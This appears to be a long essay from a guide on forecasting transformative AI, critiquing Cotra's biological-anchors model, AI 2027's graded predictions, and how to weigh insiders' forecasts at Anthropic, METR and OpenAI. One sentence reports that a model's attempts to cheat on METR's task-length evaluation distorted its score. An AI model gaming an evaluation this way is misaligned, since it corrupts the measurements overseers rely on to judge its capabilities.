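The most obvious judgements are the weights on the anchors. Cotra published them with her reasons, but no reader could check whether the medium horizon deserved 30% or 20%. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* he objected mainly to her "ecumenical" approach to combining the anchors. Bayesian reasoning combines two normal distributions for the same unknown quantity into a single, narrower one between them, whereas Cotra's weighted mixture keeps all the anchors, including those that contradict each other.

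Cotra also adjusted the anchors themselves. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, as it grows to adulthood. Her median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher. She expected machines to learn less efficiently than people, and thought a much lower figure would imply that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, had a substantial chance of being transformative.

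The extremes largely cancel out, even though these choices look arbitrary. The midpoint between the lifetime and evolution anchors on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10³⁴, which is also the medium-horizon anchor. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the date.

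The rate of algorithmic progress mattered much more, and Cotra admitted that she had spent the least time on it of the model's four main parts. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading networks released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the network that had impressed Branwen. The requirement fell 44-fold over seven years, or by half about every 16 months.

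Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, published by Grace in 2013. It was mostly about fields outside machine learning, and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed, so she didn't examine it in detail. Instead she relied on Paul Christiano, who knew the study and thought it implied a halving every 13 to 36 months. Readers of her public model learned his conclusion but not how he had reached it.

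Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score, but could not optimise a transformative model directly because none existed. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers might prefer to adjust the other way. Her argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

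### What happened to the growth rates

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an update of Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Alexander also applied this comparison to Cotra's report. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the figure from Epoch's data was about 10.7.

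The number of years it takes to grow by twelve orders of magnitude is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Starting from 2020, this takes 21.6 years at the expected rate, until about 2042, and 11.7 years at the actual rate, until about 2032. The report's median was later than 2042 because Cotra expected growth to slow after a rapid rise in spending up to 2025.

Most of the error was in the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about 3 times as efficient, which is a halving of the computation needed every seven or eight months. The forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. Both modellers left out the increasing length of training runs, which explains most of the remaining difference. The simple calculation shows how much each error matters:

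| Assumption about algorithms | Growth from everything else | Total growth a year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year, as assumed | 2.8 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Halving every 16 months, as in Hernandez and Brown | 2.8 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Halving every 13 months, the fastest in Christiano's range | 2.8 | 5.3 | 16.7 | 2037 |
| 3 times a year, from Epoch's data | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
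| 3 times a year, from Epoch's data | 3.6, from Epoch's data | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's adjustment added three to four years to her forecast. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unadjusted, the date would still have been about five years later than with the actual rate. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, but the most advanced AI still had a lot of room to improve. An expert might have guessed this in 2020, though Cotra's own expert judgement was that AlexNet made progress look too fast.

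Davidson's model gave AGI in 2030 when Crox put Epoch's figures into it. Correcting the growth rates moved the date by thirteen years, compared with ten for Davidson's feedback loop. Alexander thinks this vindicates much of Cotra's method, since the same structure with better numbers gives a date that many forecasters now find plausible. But Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of which dates are plausible.

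The comparison also tests only half the model, because AGI hasn't arrived and nobody knows whether it needs eight, twelve or twenty more orders of magnitude of compute than GPT-3. At 10.7 times a year, effective compute would have passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ around 2025, which is weak evidence against that anchor, the lowest in the model. The others remain untested. Alexander argues that AI's ability to do tasks lasting hours rules out the short horizon, but he is comparing different things. METR measures how long a task a trained model can finish, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience each lesson takes during training. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do hours of work, short horizons may be enough.

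### What the critics got right

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists largely of imagined arguments with people who had forecast AI by comparing it with brains. It begins with Moravec, whose 1988 book, in Yudkowsky's telling, projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons were almost useless for predicting when AGI would arrive, because a new approach could make the calculation irrelevant. People couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920, for reasons that no trend in effort would have captured. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late. Either existing methods would reach AGI sooner than she expected, or, if they were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

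Most people who follow AI closely now agree with Yudkowsky about the direction. The evidence for his reason is weaker, because progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The best candidate for a new approach is test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. It sped up progress from 2024, and one critic of Alexander's retrospective thought it was the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Another replied that long reasoning quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Even if the first critic is right, developers combined the new method with the scaling that Cotra had modelled.

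Karnofsky replied to the report's critics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that the report had most of the specific weaknesses they had found but still considered it very useful. As Epoch AI explains, training one enormous model with 2020 methods is an unusually crude route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound. On this reading, an arrival in the early 2030s wouldn't prove the model wrong. But Cotra had also mentioned reasons why AI might come later, such as a shortage of training data. At the time she roughly shared the model's probabilities, and a client who wanted a date would have used 2050.

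The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. If chips improve for long enough, even repeating evolution becomes affordable. Alexander thinks this objection was mistaken, because the price forecast was close and AGI may arrive before chip progress runs out. But Nostalgebraist also said in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image recognition and deserved even less trust. This was the assumption that later failed, but he didn't predict in which direction. A reader who took his advice would have had a wider range of dates but no reason to choose an earlier one.

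Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important trends such as the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. This second criticism has held up best. If Cotra had given equal probability to algorithmic progress of 1.3, 1.7 and 3 times a year, the simple calculation would have given 2042, 2038 and 2033 respectively, and an early date would have been a normal result. Her report instead gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical median.

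### Did social pressure set the date?

Several people suspect that the 2050 date came before the analysis supporting it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had reached bad timelines by invalid means, let them control funding, and promoted them over saner beliefs, and he invited readers to refute him. One participant in the wider dispute argued that any bureaucracy can commission a long report, full of equations, from someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. A reader of Alexander's retrospective suspected that if Cotra had chosen the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other number until the date sounded reasonable again.

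Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said that Cotra had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to use, and that even if she had adjusted Hernandez and Brown's figure the other way, her date would have been far too late. He is partly right. In the simple calculation, the fastest rate in Christiano's range gives 2037 instead of 2042, so her sources on algorithms allowed her to move the date by about five years, and the anchors allowed more. The reader also pointed to Cotra's later revision, in which she shortened her timeline for about five other reasons without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress. She evidently could have reached an earlier date through other reasonable choices.

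Others defended Open Philanthropy, saying that many effective altruists in 2020 expected AGI even later, so the report moved people in the right direction. Cotra noted in its footnotes that some advisers she respected had shorter timelines. In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, one participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously, but feared that saying so publicly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If this recollection is accurate, some advisers did keep early dates out of the public discussion for strategic reasons, but that wouldn't show that anyone influenced Cotra's numbers.

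It isn't clear which way the pressure would have pushed Cotra's forecast. She said in the AXRP interview that Open Philanthropy was already assuming transformative AI might come within 10 to 20 years. She wanted to know whether there was a good case for a probability of at least 10% by 2036, a figure Karnofsky had proposed in 2016. That would justify spending more on AI and making more specific bets. She estimated 15%. A foundation that wanted support for its existing plans would have been happy with any date early enough to meet that threshold, including dates well before 2050.

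The charge is hard to settle because it is about what Cotra would have done with different evidence. But because the model was public, readers didn't have to trust her motives. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay had predicted AI's progress unusually well, recalls going through her spreadsheet, replacing each number with the one he believed, and getting a median of around 2030. Another participant asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions. He also accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe, and that intuition was still central to his own work.

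Kokotajlo had earlier compared Cotra's framework to a climate model and argued that everybody's timeline should start from a version of it. Someone who thinks data is the main constraint, for instance, can enter a trend for data instead of algorithms. Two people who use the framework can then see which assumption makes their dates differ. Kokotajlo's dates differed from Cotra's mostly because he thought Cotra's estimate of the computation needed was far too high.

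### Cotra changes her mind

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds. Her 2020 report did not change, so anyone who cited "Cotra's model" after the update was citing a date she no longer believed.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. She had previously pictured AI that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientists. She now thought that automating most AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly solve the rest. If human developers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems that did the same work ten times as fast would need one. AI research also seemed easier to learn with short horizons.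 She thanked Shulman and Christiano for helping her see the lower bar, and Shulman for the idea that investment and automation could accelerate research.

One correction was factual. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because three smaller errors multiplied together. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by about 1.8 years. AI had also beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks, but she said that most of her changes came from thinking and talking with people rather than from events.

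Cotra's judgement moved in what now looks like the right direction, but she didn't correct the assumption that turned out most wrong. Some readers came closer to correcting it. One asked in the comments whether she still expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two and a half years, when newer data apparently suggested every year. Another pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems than for image recognition. That evidence was already available in 2020, in the paper she relied on most.

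Even a personal forecast is easier to criticise when the expert gives probabilities for several dates, because readers can check whether they make sense together. Readers did this with Cotra's new probabilities, which were 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year after that. Cotra explained that spending was rising quickly but couldn't do so forever. A critic accepted this but thought nobody could know that the slowdown would start around 2040, so the yearly increase should shrink more gradually.

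Cotra acknowledged pressures on her own judgement. Changing her mind a lot might make people think less of her earlier work, which gave her a reason to revise her forecast too slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and people constantly told her that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She later came third in the AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025, which is some evidence that her judgement about AI is good. But her 2022 forecast is still an expert's opinion, and readers can't rerun it as they can the report's model.

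### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* uses a newer kind of evidence. Its timelines model starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can finish, and projects when AI will become a superhuman coder. Task length is much closer to the skill being forecast than the computation done by worms and their descendants. But the projection still depends on judgements about how long a task a superhuman coder must manage, whether progress will speed up, and how well test results will carry over to real work.

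In December 2025, the forecasters added a notice to *AI 2027* that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable because the data alone couldn't settle the date. They argued, for example, that once AI can do long, difficult tasks with clear feedback, extending this to vaguer tasks shouldn't be hard. A critic objected that the extension might take decades of research, and that many readers had taken the forecast for a more scientific exercise than it was. The critic, without using a model, put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05%, but admitted that this was also a subjective guess.

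AI Futures Project could grade its own AI 2027 scenario because it contained many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that real progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario described. The revenue prediction was the most accurate. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

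The grading needed judgement as well, because the same graded predictions give different results depending on how they are averaged. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the authors averaged over categories to keep these from dominating, which gave 65% of the predicted speed. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and at 84% it would take 25 months, until spring 2027.

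An error in a published graph affected one of the most important comparisons. The length of coding task that AI could finish 80% of the time had grown at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. Compared with the incorrect curve in the graph, progress was at only 0.66 times the predicted speed, so someone who used the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule when it was on schedule. Readers could settle the matter because the prediction, the measurements and the model were all public.

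The authors then projected that if progress continued at the 65% pace, AI would go from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they used their newer AI Futures Model to adjust for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their own forecasts were later still. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after full coding automation, and Lifland expected it about two years after.

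Both men had moved their medians for AGI later since the scenario came out. This was consistent with most of the grades, though grading was only one of their methods. They have also kept revising the model, whereas Cotra's 2020 report stayed as it was.

### Comparing models with judgement

A public model has a large advantage over an expert who simply says 2040, because readers can see which assumptions produce the date. But it can also give a guess too much authority. In Cotra's report, the rate of algorithmic progress was one study's result adjusted by intuition, though it looked like an ordinary measurement. Much of the criticism went to stranger ideas, such as counting the computation of ancient worms. A careful reader would vary both the numbers that look like data and the ones that look like guesses, one at a time, to find out which matter.

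Errors are also easier to find in public models. Nostalgebraist, Hobbhahn and the commenters on Cotra's update could question her rate of algorithmic progress because she had written down the rate and its source. No outsider could check the calculations in Shulman's unpublished notes in the same way. But someone still has to correct the model after a critic finds an error. No recalculation showed how many years this one had shifted the forecast until Crox's report card in 2025.

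Expert judgement can change faster than a published model. Cotra moved her median by a decade in two years while her published model stayed the same, and a client who had phoned her in 2022 would have got a better forecast than one who downloaded the spreadsheet. But judgement is also less stable. Cotra said that her own probabilities fluctuated when she wrote the report, and would have been meaningfully different on another day or with differently worded questions. A model's output stays the same until someone changes it, so its revisions are easier to interpret. The AI Futures Project gets some of both advantages by updating its model regularly and publishing its authors' personal forecasts beside the results.

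The case for expert judgement is strongest when important evidence doesn't fit the model. Cotra deliberately left events that might halt AI research out of her report. One reader of her 2022 update argued that governments could restrict chip factories as they have restricted nuclear power, and that if this delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that left it out would look bad. An expert on regulation could estimate the probability of such a delay, which can't be derived from trends in chip prices.

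Evidence can also conflict. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures authors think doubling coding speed would still speed up AI research as a whole by much less, because experiments have to wait for computing power. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the older trial, the staff's estimates of their own speed and the wait for computing power. That decision affects how soon a model predicts AI will speed up its own development.

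An expert who adjusts a model's output for such reasons should be able to explain the adjustment. Lifland adds a year and a half to his model's date for the Automated Coder, which is small enough that a client can ask about it and decide whether to accept it. Cotra made a similar adjustment to algorithmic progress, and because she had explained it, people could later work out that it had added between three and four years of error to her forecast.

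## What do insiders know, and how far can their forecasts be trusted?

The best reason to ask a person instead of consulting a public model is that the person may have seen unpublished results. Insiders see such results by working at an AI developer or at an evaluator such as METR. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still list the kinds of data it had seen, which gives outsiders a good idea of what an insider might know.

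### What insiders see first

Insiders know how well unreleased models perform. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

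One company's results may not apply to the whole field, though. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell from about 2 to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices of method.

Insiders also know what training runs their company is planning, and METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would score. This knowledge should help a lot in predicting next year's benchmark scores, because scaling laws have been reliable over short extrapolations. It helps much less in predicting AGI, because the amount of computation AGI will need can't be worked out from the size of the next training run.

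Staff also learn which approaches have failed. Outsiders mostly read about the ones that worked, so they may expect a fashionable idea to produce gains next year even though a developer has already tried it and given up. But a failure today is weak evidence about the long run, since the idea may work once developers have more computing power. Staff at one company may know nothing about what failed at another.

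Internal measures of AI-assisted research have the most bearing on AGI timelines, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring AGI much sooner. But these measures are hard to interpret. Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR thinks the company is improving its models only about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Both estimates could be right if research has to wait for computing power, but staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

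OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their estimated success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these inside figures. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can do in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has published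 less detail.

METR's own conclusions are narrower than Zvi's. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information. Its estimate of a doubling also covers only well-specified tasks. METR later had AI systems design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A large part of the disagreement about AGI is over how far progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to work that needs judgement, and nothing METR was able to publish settles that question.

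### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Six months later he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon after, he told an interviewer that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

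Amodei never said whose code his forecast covered or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing in autumn 2025. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast for code in general, and Claude gave it an F.

| What "the code" might mean | Estimated share written by AI |
|---|---|
| All code anywhere | About 40% |
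| All code anywhere that goes into production | 20% to 25% |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% |
| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

The first two estimates are a chatbot's interpretation of industry surveys, so they deserve little weight. The others come from an AI safety group that follows Anthropic closely, but readers can't check them because they rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

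Redwood's author concluded that Amodei's forecast had failed even on the charitable assumption that he meant only Anthropic. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, called it "false in the relevant sense" because the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure. A script can generate any number of lines that nobody needs. One reader replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code, but thought that Amodei, who had been discussing jobs, probably meant economically useful code. The reader also doubted that Redwood's assumption was charitable, since companies that write routine software might use AI more than Anthropic does.

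The number would also be a weaker measure of AI's effect on research than it seems. Redwood's author guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. A reader would have been surprised if they were less than four times as productive. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei said that a company in this position usually needs just as many software engineers.

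Amodei seems to have been early but right about the direction. Redwood's author expected the forecast to come true for Anthropic's merged code 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. At ten months, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny is not a typical engineer, though, and Amodei may have made the mistake in March of looking at the company's keenest users and expecting everyone else to catch up within months.

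### Other forecasts from AI companies

Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata graded this "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk then similarly forecast superintelligence for 2025 or, failing that, 2026. A client who keeps only the latest version of such a forecast won't notice that the date is moving.

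Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight hours by mid-2026. At a 50% success rate on METR's software tasks, this came true early, because Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. But at an 80% success rate, METR's best result was still only about three hours in May. The forecast as jessicata recorded it doesn't specify a success rate, so whether it was correct depends on which of these reasonable readings is used.

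OpenAI was too cautious about scientific discovery. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that by November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. This is much more than a very small discovery, and it came more than a year before 2028.

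Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI, and they came from outsiders as well as company staff. She warns that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. Her list therefore can't show how accurate insiders are as a group.

A more important test will come soon, because Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. One reader pointed out that the company was describing tasks that take hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas a Nobel-winning discovery takes years. Redwood's author worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit a failed forecast. A client should write down now what would count as failure, before anyone has a reason to reinterpret the forecast.

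### The METR staff poll

Evaluators see many models before the public does and don't sell the models. Late in 2025 Nikola Jurkovic, who works at the evaluator METR, informally asked colleagues how long a software task AI would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. The best result at the time was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the figure would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers.

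These answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours. If task length had kept doubling every seven months, as it had over the long run, it would have reached about 10 hours by the end of 2026. If it had kept doubling every four months, as it had more recently, it would have reached about 27 hours. The staff therefore expected growth between the two trends, closer to the faster one.

METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then fixed a bug in March and lowered the estimate to about 12. Even if task length doubled only every seven months after the model's February release, it would pass 32 hours before the end of the year, so 29% now looks too low. But METR had few tasks hard enough to measure such a model, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result alone couldn't show whether AI had passed either of the poll's thresholds.

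The staff had foreseen this problem. They had put the chance that the question would have a clear answer at only about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the title of its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

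Cotra, who now works at METR, made the same kind of forecast in January 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, she called that forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

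She had extrapolated from METR's published results with a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, so her mistake had little to do with access. Task length had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and she later calculated that continuing at that rate would have given her 54 hours. Anyone with METR's public chart could have done the same calculation. For a question like this, a client should ask whether the insider has used any private evidence.

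### Reasons to discount what insiders say

Companies can raise money more easily if investors think their products are about to transform the economy. Employees who own shares also benefit if investors think so. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* said this could be the largest such sale ever. Predicting an early date for AGI also helps a company recruit, since ambitious researchers want to be where AGI will be built. Staff may also not want to contradict their chief executive in public.

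Financial interest can't fully explain why insiders expect AGI soon, because people at nonprofits expect it too. In an earlier informal poll, Jurkovic found that more than half of METR's staff had a median date for AGI before the end of 2030. His best guess for the true share was about 80%. He defined AGI as AI able to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. Its staff may expect AGI soon because of what they have seen, or they may have joined because they already expected it. A client can try to separate these explanations by asking what date each person would have given before taking the job, and what evidence has changed it since.

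Confidentiality creates a different bias, because a company can choose which facts outsiders hear. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted its summary and Anthropic could then edit it, though METR signed off on the final text. Even if everything in such a report is true, readers can't tell what the company would have stopped METR from including.

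Insiders have some incentives to forecast later dates, so it would be a mistake to assume that they all exaggerate. Rapid progress may alarm governments or bring a company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, and the company may also want to keep rivals from learning what works.

### Findings against interest

Defenders of the companies point out that they sometimes publish results that make progress look slower than investors might hope. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. OpenAI wrote in its November report that people are still central to its research, and Naam based much of his case against early dates on the low success rates it reported. A company that only wanted to generate excitement could have left these results out.

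Anthropic's August figure is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. The company had written a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate of the acceleration factor in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

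The low figure may not have been against Anthropic's interest either. A figure below two might disappoint investors, but it also makes a safety threshold seem further away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic need not have chosen its wording to make the threshold seem distant, but a client still has to consider all of a company's interests before treating a statement as an admission.

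Giving METR access was a more convincing sign of openness, because Anthropic showed its critics the private report and let them publish their disagreement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing the causes of the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

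METR's conclusion also deserves some weight because, according to Zvi, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Confidential evidence is more persuasive when it changes the mind of someone with no stake in the answer. However, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

### Using an opinion nobody can check

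Suppose a client gives the Automated Coder a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. An insider says it will probably arrive by then but can't explain why. The client should consider how likely the insider would be to say this if the milestone weren't coming. An enthusiast might say it 80% of the time if the milestone is coming and 50% of the time if it isn't. That multiplies the odds by 1.6 and raises the client's probability from 20% to 29%. A more careful insider might say it 60% of the time if the milestone is coming and only 10% if it isn't, which would raise the probability to 60%. These percentages are guesses, but writing them down makes the client decide how much weight to give the secret evidence.

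The client should keep two versions of the forecast, one with the confidential opinion and one without it, so that readers who distrust the source can use the second. Keeping both also prevents private advice, such as Shulman's to Open Philanthropy, from being hidden in a forecast that appears to rest on public evidence.

An insider who can't reveal the evidence may still be able to make a forecast that others can check later. For example, they might give a probability that AI will pass a particular score by June, and let the client publish the forecast after that date. A few such forecasts would show whether the insider's access helps with short-range questions.

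For each confidential opinion, the client should record the date, the exact event being forecast and the probability the source gave, along with any financial stake the source has and what their employer prevents them from saying. If the source can't be named, a description such as "researcher at a leading developer who has seen internal benchmark results" is much more useful than "industry source". When a company has reviewed a written answer, the client should note whether the company could change the wording and whether the conclusion depends on anything the company removed.

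It is especially important to note whether the person saw the evidence or heard about it from somebody else. At a conference in 2025, an Anthropic employee said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, but the employee may only have been repeating what Amodei had said. Redwood's author later decided that the claim was false, and now trusts precise claims in Anthropic's formal reports on its models much more than casual remarks, because the company has more ways to catch errors in the reports.

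## How should experts be chosen and questioned?

Careful notes on each opinion are of little use to a client if everyone they asked thinks alike, or if the question was worded in a way that favoured a particular answer. Both problems are common. In a large survey, changing only the wording moved the median answer by decades.

### Choosing whom to ask

When Zershaaneh Qureshi compiled individual forecasts of transformative AI, she listed well-known people in the field and looked for predictions they had made in the previous few years. Many had made none, and the forecasts she found leaned heavily towards short timelines. She suspected that her method favoured such forecasts, because she was new to AI safety and the people she had heard of first were those most worried about AI. She therefore looked for sceptics and added the economist Robin Hanson, partly because he had put rough numbers on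 his view.

One reader found it odd to see Hanson listed alongside leading AI researchers, and added that sceptics give numbers less often, so a list of published forecasts will lean towards early dates even if the compiler searches hard. Qureshi replied that she wanted to show the range of opinion and didn't think every forecast deserved equal weight. That is a sensible way to choose people to interview, but such a list can't show how common each view is, because the compiler decides how many forecasts of each kind to include.

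Unlike someone collecting published forecasts, a client who talks to experts can ask a sceptic who has never named a date to name one. The client can also ask each expert to name the best-informed person who disagrees with them. This helps the client get beyond one circle of friends, which matters because so many people in the field have learned from each other.

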